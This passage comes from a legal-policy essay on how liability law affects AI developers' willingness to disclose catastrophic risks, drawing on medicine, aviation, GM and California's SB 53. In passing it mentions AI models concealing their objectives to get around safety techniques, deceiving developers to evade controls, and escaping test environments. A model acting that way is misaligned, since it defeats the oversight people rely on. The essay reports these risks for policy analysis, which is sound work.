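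| The estimate is part of a file showing great care, which lowers the chance of conviction by 5 points | −$5 million | $10 million | Speaking |
| Concealment comes to light only if there is a trial | $20 million | $2 million | Silence |

The last row may be the most realistic for an estimate that only a few people have seen. Even if a trial were certain to expose the concealment, the fine would have to exceed $1 billion before disclosing the estimate cost less than concealing it. Audits and whistleblowers can change this because they may expose a concealed estimate before anyone dies.

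The model leaves out other reasons to speak, such as conscience, recruitment and a wish to influence legislation. It also treats the company as one decision-maker. A company can pay a fine, but an executive would have to serve a prison sentence herself, so she may prefer silence even when speaking would be better for the company.

### Ramakrishnan's argument

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits discourages frontier developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Most of the article nonetheless defends negligence law as the best basis for civil claims against AI developers. In 2024, he wrote in the Wall Street Journal that this area of law was the best way to regulate AI, but he now thinks that highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and that the government urgently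 needs to regulate developers before harm occurs.

He argues that a company already has a commercial reason not to look very hard for faults in its product, because finding one may lose it customers. Lawsuits add to that pressure. An injured person can use a test record to show that the product was capable of causing the injury, and also that the company knew, which may lead to punitive damages on top of compensation. The company can use the same record as proof that it took care.

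Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but their regulators can require them to test products and report hazards. Ramakrishnan argues that AI developers have no comparable regulator. He also thinks ignorance is more dangerous in AI than in most industries, because much of the expertise is inside the companies and some of the worst risks, such as a system evading human control, are still poorly understood.

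One of his examples shows that the problem affects more than speech. A developer can keep a model on its own servers, where it can log what people do with it, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Without logs, victims of a cyberattack will find it harder to prove which model the criminal used. Because causation must be proved, the developer has a reason to publish the weights, even though doing so is riskier.

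Some scholars would make developers pay for the harm they cause whether or not they were at fault. Ramakrishnan thinks this would only partly solve the problem. Liability would no longer depend on what a developer knew, but evidence of knowledge could still increase the damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more costly to the company.

All of this concerns civil law. Developers may be more tempted to avoid learning about risks under criminal law, because ignorance of a risk is usually a complete defence to recklessness but often no defence to negligence. However, prosecutions are much rarer than lawsuits, so developers may worry about them less.

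Ramakrishnan points out that a developer with less than a trillion dollars in assets has little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost one trillion or five, since either would bankrupt it. Executives can still go to prison after their company goes bankrupt, so criminal penalties could deter them when damages no longer do.

He predicts what a self-interested company would do, but accepts that AI companies are not entirely self-interested. The article relies on experience with toxic substances and other dangerous products, and does not measure whether lawsuits have led AI developers to test or disclose less.

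### The argument that documentation lowers liability

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues almost the opposite, that openness is in a developer's own interest because thorough safety documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers.

Their argument relies on how American courts judge negligence. A court asks what a reasonable company would have done, and voluntary standards can help answer that. In its framework for managing AI risks, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests preparing a plan for halting a system whose risks are unacceptable. A developer with records showing that it made and followed such a plan can argue that it acted reasonably, while one that had no plan may have trouble explaining why.

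Kierans and colleagues support this with examples from other industries. They cite research on nuclear power in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good governance records could reduce liability and make insurance easier to get. They also argue that requiring makers of aviation software to document it throughout its life has reduced legal uncertainty without stifling innovation.

At least one AI developer has already used its testing as a defence. In 2025, the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to court papers that Ramakrishnan quotes, the company replied that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly and pointed to its published safety scorecard. OpenAI could hardly have made that argument if it had not run the tests and recorded the results.

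A company does not know what a test will show until it has run it. Records of clean results and prompt repairs help the company, but a record showing that managers ignored a serious warning is very damaging. Kierans and colleagues accept that a company may face legal consequences if it acknowledges catastrophic risks, commits to safety standards and then ignores them. Their advice is therefore much better for a developer that intends to act on what it finds than for one that has already decided to release the model.

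The nuclear and aviation examples also come from industries where regulators require everyone to keep records, so no company can gain an advantage by keeping fewer. The argument is much weaker for public forecasts, because an executive can use a file of tests to show that she was careful, but not her statement to an interviewer that there is a 20% chance of disaster.

### Why silence is poor protection

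Executives who stop discussing a risk publicly still know about it. Prosecutors can look for evidence of that knowledge in test logs and messages, or ask former employees what they told their managers. In their Axios column, *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) predict countless court fights over AI, with "a historic paper trail to tap". Cancelling a test to avoid learning the result could amount to wilful blindness. Destroying test results or other records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

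Lawyers can lawfully keep some of this material out of court through attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to get legal advice but not the underlying facts. A company can hire outside investigators through a law firm and try to bring their reports under the privilege.

Research on cybersecurity suggests that this can damage safety. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers and technical investigators. They found that lawyers often told investigators to leave out recommendations or not to write a report, and limited who could see the findings. This could leave the staff who had to repair the system knowing less about what had gone wrong.

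This is probably the closest parallel to the third step of the chain. The investigators were technical experts at companies that feared litigation, and AI developers already deal with security breaches in much the same legal setting. The interviews show that fear of litigation can restrict information inside a company even after someone has found the problem, but they do not show how much less secure the companies became.

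### Apologies in medicine

Hospitals used to discourage doctors from admitting mistakes, for fear of lawsuits. In 2001, the University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about medical errors, apologising, and offering compensation when its own review found it at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared its claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007. New claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from about 2.1 to 0.75. Total liability costs also fell.

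The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan towards the end of the period, so it cannot show that openness caused the whole decline. But its findings make it hard to argue that admitting mistakes led to a large increase in lawsuits.

Many states have laws that only prevent patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court, and these have done less well. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) studied eight years of malpractice claims, using an insurer's data on 90% of the country's doctors in one specialty. The laws were associated with more lawsuits and larger payments for doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, and made no substantial difference for surgeons. One explanation is that patients learn from apologies about mistakes they would not otherwise have noticed, and can then sue even though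 the apologies are inadmissible.

The Michigan results are most relevant to AI incidents that have a known victim whom the company can compensate. They provide little evidence about forecasts of extinction, because no particular person learns from such a forecast that she has a claim. Doctors also rarely face prison for an honest mistake, so they may react more strongly to a serious threat of prosecution than the evidence about lawsuits suggests.

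### Confidential reports in aviation

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles Airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about the approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took it over the following year. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not fine or suspend a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. The scheme now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

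In 2001, Denmark introduced confidential reporting for aviation staff, with protection from punishment for those who reported their own mistakes, except in serious cases such as gross negligence. Reports to the Danish air traffic control service rose from about 15 in the previous year to 980 in the first year of the new system. The law also made it an offence not to report an incident, so the protection can't explain the whole increase. But an increase that large suggests that controllers had been leaving many incidents unreported.

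A similar scheme could work for AI near misses, such as an agent that briefly escaped a test environment. Reports would be harder to keep anonymous, because there are thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a careful reader could often guess which developer a report came from. The comparison is also poor for an executive who expects a danger and plans to go ahead. A pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude is describing a mistake, and the FAA would not protect him if he announced that he planned to do it again.

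### Environmental audits

Companies that audit their own compliance with environmental law face a choice closer to an AI developer's, because they decide whether to look for violations. Beginning with Oregon in 1993, many American states gave companies a privilege that kept these audits out of court, immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed, or both. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed a general privilege but reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations.

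The evidence on these policies is mixed. A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found little sign that the state laws had led factories to carry out more audits. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report themselves through the EPA's disclosure programme if state law gave them immunity for doing so, which supports the view that legal fear keeps companies quiet. But facilities were also more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement, such as an inspection.

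The second finding matters for AI because it shows that the threat of punishment can prompt disclosure as well as prevent it. A company that expects an inspector to find a violation may gain by reporting it first. In the numerical example, inspections would raise the chance that concealment is discovered. The effect may be weaker for AI, because an inspector can measure what comes out of a factory's pipe far more easily than predict what an AI model might do next year.

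### General Motors' words to avoid

General Motors is the clearest example of legal caution affecting how engineers write. In May 2014, the company agreed to pay a $35 million civil penalty for reporting a faulty ignition switch late. The switch could turn off the engine while the car was moving, which also disabled the airbags. The company's compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths.

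The documents released with the settlement included a 2008 training presentation that listed 69 words and phrases for employees to avoid in writing. Some were exaggerations, such as "rolling sarcophagus" and "Kevorkianesque", but the list also included "safety" and "defect". The presentation suggested writing that something "does not perform to design" instead of calling it a defect.

In an investigation for GM, the lawyer Anton Valukas found that some employees took no notes at important safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want them to. Investigators could not trace this belief to a clear instruction. Good legal advice may therefore not prevent over-caution, since engineers may follow a rule that no lawyer gave them.

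The example applies quite well to AI. Researchers at a developer could easily come to believe they should write "unexpected behaviour" instead of "escape", and a manager who read the milder phrase might not realise that she needed to stop a test. But vocabulary was only one of GM's problems. Valukas also found that for years engineers had failed to understand that the switch could disable the airbags, and nobody can say how many lives plainer writing would have saved.

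The careful wording also failed to protect GM. In 2015, the company agreed to forfeit $900 million to settle a federal criminal case over hiding the defect from its regulator. The list of forbidden words, presumably meant to reduce GM's legal risk, became one of the most embarrassing documents in the affair.

### The L'Aquila earthquake trial

On 6 April 2009, an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Small tremors had frightened residents for months, and a government commission on major risks had met in the city six days before the earthquake to discuss the tremors. Bernardo De Bernardinis, a senior civil protection official, told a television interviewer that the situation looked favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine.

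In October 2012, a court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter through negligence, and sentenced each to six years in prison. Prosecutors claimed that they had assessed the risk badly and given residents false reassurance, not that they should have predicted the earthquake. In 2014, an appeals court acquitted the other six and gave De Bernardinis a suspended two-year sentence. Italy's highest court upheld that result in 2015.

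The physicist Luciano Maiani, who headed the commission by the time of the convictions, resigned in protest, saying that its members could not work calmly under such conditions. So prosecution can drive experts out of public advisory roles, even when the convictions are later overturned.

But the trial is often a misleading comparison for AI, because the defendants were in trouble for sounding too calm, while an AI executive in a recklessness case would be in trouble partly for having sounded alarmed. A law that punishes reassurance gives experts a reason to warn too often. In January 2013, three months after the convictions, officials in Tuscany passed on a warning of a possible earthquake, and thousands of people left their homes. No serious earthquake followed. One false alarm does not prove that the officials feared prosecution, but such a fear would encourage this sort of mistake.

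### Evidence from AI companies in 2025 and 2026

As of early December 2026, no known public report shows that an AI company or employee withheld a warning for fear of prosecution. The nearest case involves employment contracts. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation into Google DeepMind's London laboratory. Many employees there had signed agreements not to disparage the company, sometimes as a condition of being hired. Some said the agreements prevented them from talking about the harms of AI, and dozens joined an internal discussion of the agreements.

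It is unclear whether Google would enforce the agreements, or whether British law would allow it to. One employee told the Post that even an unenforceable agreement served "to basically intimidate people". This suggests that legal threats can silence researchers without anyone going to court. But the staff feared their employer, not a prosecutor, and changing the law of recklessness would not remove the contracts.

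Other evidence suggests that AI developers would keep speaking openly about risk. Florida quoted Altman's warnings against him in June 2026. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Amodei still warned in September that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet within six to 12 months. Axios noted that Evan Hubinger made his remarks about human extinction only weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher's Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire* described his remarks as a potential complication for the sale, so the most obvious risk of speaking was commercial.

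Anthropic's share offering was a useful test of how lawyers would handle such warnings. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how they would describe the end of civilisation as a risk to investors. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus, published on 26 October, warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside Anthropic share the concern. The prospectus also discloses that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned they are.

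The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing takes up 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Ortutay. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts it at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as the one in Meta's filing.

Fear of legal action can also lead a company to say more, because investors can sue over an omitted risk. However, the prospectus passages that Nolan quotes describe dangers without saying how likely they are, whereas Amodei has given percentages in interviews. Prospectuses normally omit such estimates, so their absence doesn't show that anyone removed a number. The passages do suggest that a legally cautious company would list many possible disasters without giving an estimate that a prosecutor could quote.

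Anthropic has also given outsiders more access. In *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)*, Neely (2026) describes an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's offices and internal tools, and METR can publish its risk assessments without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in categories defined in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. A company terrified of creating evidence would be unlikely to agree to this. But Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned about safety, so its behaviour may not be typical.

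It is too early to conclude that prosecution would silence nobody, because no prosecutor has yet charged a developer over catastrophic risk and the nonprofits' lawsuit is only a few weeks old. Silence is also hard to observe, since an executive who turns down an interview on legal advice usually doesn't say why. A better test would compare what each developer publishes in its system cards before and after the first criminal charge, especially the results that make its models look dangerous.

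### Whether the candid would suffer most

Suppose two executives each believe that their company's model has a 5% chance of helping someone start an epidemic, and both release it without a good enough reason. One has disclosed that belief in interviews, and the other has told nobody. A prosecutor may be able to convict only the first, though both knowingly took the same risk. This seems unfair, and it rewards the executive who did not tell the public about the risk.

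One reply is that the candid executive would be convicted for releasing the model, not for talking about its risks, since she could have given the same interviews without releasing it. The silent executive is equally guilty in principle and has escaped conviction only because the evidence is weaker. Criminal law does not excuse one offender because another left less evidence.

The reply is less convincing if prosecutors use interviews to choose defendants. An executive who warns people about a danger may well be helping them, unlike a burglar who leaves fingerprints. A case from medicine shows how badly this can turn out. In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. Vaught admitted the mistake to colleagues immediately. The hospital did not report it to regulators,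 although the law required it to.

In 2022, a jury acquitted Vaught of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and neglect, and she received three years' probation. No prosecutor charged the hospital. Nursing organisations warned that the case would discourage others from admitting errors. Prosecutors argued that she had ignored several warnings while getting the drug, so the case against her did not depend only on her admission of the error. Still, a nurse watching the trial could reasonably have concluded that the hospital's approach was safer.

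Prosecutors could reduce this unfairness by starting with test records and release decisions, which every developer has, instead of public statements. Executives who mislead the public do not always escape legal action either. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 accuse it of giving consumers false reassurance about ChatGPT, and Neely points out that their legal theory is based on what the company said about safety. A developer that gives neither warnings nor reassurance has made no claim for a state to call deceptive and no admission for a prosecutor to quote, and it loses nothing by keeping quiet unless a law requires it to disclose what it knows.

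## Laws that punish dangerous conduct without penalising candour

The law of recklessness can leave a developer that discloses a danger worse off than one that takes the same risk without disclosing it. A better law would favour the one that discloses, or at least treat the two alike.

Legislatures can increase the penalties for staying silent about catastrophic risks or reduce the legal danger of acknowledging them. They can also write offences that apply regardless of what anyone at the company believed.

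### Compulsory disclosure

A disclosure law removes the choice to stay silent on the subjects it covers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

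The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
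- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. Two deaths in a shooting would fall far short of it, as would a series of separate suicides.

The European Union's AI Act instead uses the term "systemic risk" for risks from the most capable general-purpose models that could spread widely and harm public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Kierans and colleagues explain that systemic risk depends on what a model can do, so the Act's duties can apply before anyone has chosen a use for the model.

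| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | More than 10^26 training operations | Presumed above 10^25, or designated by the European Commission |
| Main disclosures | Published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | The same, with a more detailed framework | Risk assessments and technical documents, mostly for the regulator |
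| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblower protection | For safety staff | None in the act | Through a general EU directive |
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect in January 2027 | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |

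Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties in California and New York. They must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from using models internally. They must also follow their own safety frameworks.

Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers overstating the risk as well as understating it, so a company might break it if its chief executive put the risk at 10% in interviews but told colleagues it was 1%. The ban applies only to statements, so an executive can decline to be interviewed without breaking it.

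SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents when they report a specific and substantial danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers. It does not protect a public post like the one in which Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. EU law does protect some public disclosures, for example when a danger to the public is imminent.

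California also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and to share its reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. A report that accuses an officer or director need not be shared with that person. In a criminal case, a director who had received a warning this way could not easily deny knowing about the danger.

Neither state gives developers immunity in return for disclosure. Both laws leave duties under other laws in place, so a prosecutor could use a compulsory report as evidence of recklessness. The confidential reports are exempt from public records requests, but New York's regulator must consider passing them to the state attorney general.

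The main weakness of the state laws is that their penalties are too small. In the earlier numerical example, writing down an estimate added $20 million to a developer's expected penalty, and concealment had a 10% chance of being discovered. California's $1 million maximum fine would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of concealment. The fine would have to exceed $200 million to make concealment more expensive than writing the estimate down. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover exceeds that amount for any company with turnover above about $6.7 billion, though regulators rarely impose the maximum.

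The state laws can also penalise ambitious safety commitments. Since a developer must obey its own framework, one that promises extensive testing and falls slightly short is in more legal trouble than one that promised very little. Neither state requires a developer to publish its executives' estimates of the probability of extinction or any other disaster.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to catch violations. The group campaigns for stronger AI regulation, but SB 53 supports its point, because the law does not require an independent audit.

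Many near misses also fall outside the duty to report incidents. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls counts even without an injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face met that description.

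### Federal attempts to replace the state laws

Congress could override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the draft's disclosure provisions borrowed heavily from laws in California and New York, and from a similar Illinois law that the governor was then about to sign. According to DLA Piper, the draft could have pre-empted all three, but it exempted state laws of "general applicability".

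That exception matters for recklessness because manslaughter and reckless endangerment laws apply to everyone, not only AI developers. If Congress passed such a law without strong disclosure duties of its own, states could lose their rules requiring developers to disclose risks but keep the criminal offences that give developers a reason to stay quiet.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) lists civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. If each day of concealment counted, a developer that hid an estimate for a year could owe $365 million, enough to make honesty cost less than concealment in the numerical example. But the bill as introduced would still pre-empt state safeguards, and Americans for Responsible Innovation complained that it gave whistleblowers no way to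 report violations.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on another draft in September. The draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by 17 September.

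### Offences of concealment

A legislature can also make it a crime to hide a danger, as section 387 of California's Penal Code does. Under the text published by FindLaw, companies and managers who learn of a serious concealed danger have 15 days to inform the state's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, and warn affected employees in writing. They must do both immediately if someone faces an imminent risk of death or great bodily harm. They generally have no duty to report a danger that the company fixes within the deadline.

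Under section 387, a manager who knowingly stays silent can go to prison for up to three years, and a company can be fined up to $1 million. A timely warning avoids liability under the section, and prosecutors cannot use it against a manager in any criminal case except one for perjury or making a false statement. The section does well on the test of candour because it protects managers who give warning.

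Suppose the manager of a delivery firm reports that a van's brakes are failing and then sends the van out anyway. A prosecutor could not use the report against her, but could still call the mechanic who told her about the brakes. The statute does not give the firm the same protection, so the report might be evidence against the firm.

Notification can also lead to an inspection. Cal/OSHA's *Corporate Criminal Liability Act* (1991), a chapter of its policy manual, tells staff to inspect a workplace immediately if a report suggests an imminent hazard within the agency's jurisdiction. If the hazard falls under another agency's jurisdiction, Cal/OSHA must notify that agency within 24 hours.

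Section 387 would rarely apply to AI as it stands. The danger must fall under the authority of a listed agency, and the list includes regulators of food, aircraft, cars and nuclear power, but no AI regulator. The danger must also carry a "substantial probability" of death, great bodily harm or serious exposure to a hazardous substance, so a developer might reasonably think it did not have to report a 1% chance of catastrophe. The legislature could add an agency to the list and set a lower probability threshold for risks to large numbers of people.

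The mental element could also cause problems because the section defines "actual knowledge" as having information that would convince a reasonable person in the manager's position. A manager who has seen the evidence and sincerely doubts it could therefore be guilty. That makes silence riskier, but it also gives a nervous manager a reason not to ask for the information.

Ramakrishnan suggests civil penalties to discourage such ignorance. A developer that injured someone could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired independent investigators. After a catastrophe, officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire independent investigators.

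### Safe harbours and privileges

A legislature can protect what people say instead of punishing silence, and American highway law is a useful model. A federal programme that pays for safer roads requires states to list their most dangerous locations. The states worried that injured drivers would use the lists in lawsuits, so Congress kept the lists and the supporting data out of damages cases.

The Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a case about a woman's death at an intersection for which a Washington county had sought federal improvement money. The Court held that the rule protected material an agency compiled for the funding programme, but not accident reports the sheriff collected for other reasons. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer's risk report out of a criminal trial while leaving the original test logs available.

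Congress used much the same approach for cyberattacks in 2022. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, nobody can use a company's required incident report, or a document created solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. The act does not protect records the company made for any other purpose.

In the numerical example, this kind of rule would remove the extra $20 million cost of an honest report. Its main weakness is that it could hide the clearest proof of what an executive knew. It also would do little for public debate if it covered only reports to a regulator, because an executive's lawyers would still advise her not to give interviews.

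The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies from private securities suits over public predictions that turn out to be wrong, if they give meaningful warnings about what could change the outcome. But it protects a company only from liability for the prediction itself, while an AI executive needs protection from prosecutors using a prediction to prove a different offence. The Act's protection also excludes initial public offerings, so it would not have covered Anthropic's first prospectus, and it encourages long lists of standard warnings that investors may not read.

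### Whether a company could buy immunity by confessing

Critics could object that a safe harbour would let a developer announce a serious risk, release the model anyway and escape punishment. This would be a strong objection to immunity for the release itself. Under a similar rule, a driver could report her bad brakes to the police, drive down a hill anyway and avoid prosecution for endangering the people at the bottom.

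The objection is much weaker if the law protects only the statement. The jury would not hear about the driver's phone call, but it could still hear from the mechanic, examine the van and convict her. If there was no other evidence of what she knew, she might go free, but so might a driver who had never made the call. To leave her better off than a driver who stayed silent, the law would also have to punish silence, as section 387 does.

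Some guilty people would still benefit. Prosecutors would have less evidence against an executive who would have spoken publicly anyway, and a company might try to put every damaging fact in a protected report. The rule in *Guillen* limits that tactic, because ordinary test records and internal messages do not become protected when someone copies them into the report.

It also matters how far the protection covers evidence found through the statement. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, gave televised testimony to Congress under an order that barred prosecutors from using it, directly or indirectly. In 1990, an appeals court set aside his convictions, partly because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. If an AI law protected public warnings as broadly, those warnings could have influenced almost any witness. A law on voluntary disclosures could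 instead bar prosecutors from using the statement itself but let them use evidence it led them to. Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, so a legislature could apply this narrower rule to their compulsory reports too.

The protection should probably not cover false statements. A company should also lose the protection if it relies on the report to show that it was careful, because the jury would otherwise hear only the parts that helped the defence.

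### Offences defined by conduct

A law can avoid most arguments about belief by prohibiting a specific dangerous act. Under federal law on dangerous pathogens, for example, someone who knowingly possesses certain listed agents without the required registration can go to prison for up to five years. The prosecutor does not have to show that the person thought an outbreak was likely.

An equivalent AI offence could cover training a model beyond a licensed limit, releasing one without a required test, or running cyber tests with reduced safeguards before an outside inspector has checked the containment. For the last of these, prosecutors would have to prove that the company knowingly ran the test and that no inspection had taken place. An executive's interviews about extinction would be largely irrelevant, so a developer would be in the same position whether or not it had publicly acknowledged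 the risk.

Some of the new laws already contain civil versions of such rules. According to DLA Piper, Illinois's law is the only one of the three state laws that requires third-party audits. New York will prohibit large developers from developing, deploying or operating frontier models there without a current disclosure statement. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce impose emergency restrictions on a developer when a catastrophic risk is imminent. Proving that a company disobeyed an order would be much easier than proving that its executives consciously disregarded a risk.

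The disadvantage of such laws is that legislators must know which acts are dangerous. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is easy to check, but more efficient training methods could produce an equally dangerous model below it. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year. A required test can also become outdated. Recklessness law would still be useful if a developer passed the test but released a model knowing about a danger the test did not measure.

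Licensing can also bring back the incentive to stay silent, because an applicant who describes a danger might receive a stricter limit than a competitor who hides the same danger. To counter this, inspectors would need to run their own tests, and a false application would need to carry a serious penalty.

### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Strict liability goes further by holding a developer responsible even if it was not at fault. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. It imagines an AI agent hiring several people for small jobs that together amount to a crime. The workers may all be unaware of the plan, and criminal law does not treat the agent as capable of intent, so there may be nobody to convict under the ordinary rules.

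Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 already contains a similar offence. Employers must protect the public from risks created by their work, as far as is reasonably practicable, and the prosecution does not have to prove that anyone knew of the danger. In a 1993 case against London's Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that exposing people to a possible danger from bacteria in a cooling system was enough for a conviction, whether or not anyone had inhaled them. The employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, so a developer with honest safety records could be much better placed than one that had avoided writing anything down.

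Strict criminal liability can punish people who are not to blame. The *Model Penal Code* addresses this by generally treating offences without a mental element as "violations", which are punishable by a fine but not imprisonment. Without proof of fault, lawmakers would find it hard to justify long prison sentences for a catastrophe.

A civil version avoids the stigma of a conviction. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a system modelled on nuclear power liability for events in which AI causes a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable to outside victims, even if it had been careful, and the law would cap its liability and require it to carry insurance for that amount. The American precedent is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which, as Kierans and colleagues explain, limits liability to the maximum insurance available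 to the industry. This arrangement can speed up compensation, but it does not reduce the damage a disaster could do.

Ramakrishnan's argument about bankruptcy applies especially to strict liability. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion of damage and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns show each programme's cost plus the developer's expected loss under strict liability, first without insurance and then with full insurance at a price that exactly matches the risk.

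| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Total without insurance | Total with full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Without insurance, the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so the basic programme is cheapest. With full insurance, the comprehensive programme is cheapest because it reduces the premium so much. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence, under which a careful developer has some chance of avoiding liability altogether. Compulsory insurance can also solve this problem, provided insurers can tell which programme a developer has adopted.

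That condition also matters for candour. If insurers relied on developers' own risk estimates, they would charge an honest developer more than a competitor that claimed its model was safe. Insurers would need to do their own inspections and refuse to cover companies that hid information. Trout expects them to do this because they would have few past disasters to base prices on. He points out that nuclear insurers already send specialist engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear industry's own safety body once helped force out a utility's top executives by passing ignored warnings to the utility's board and the federal regulator.

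It is unclear whether anyone could insure the largest AI risks, as Anthropic has acknowledged to investors. Trout suggests that the government help cover losses that private insurers cannot. Even a government guarantee would be worthless after human extinction, so insurance could reduce the risk of extinction only by making developers more careful.
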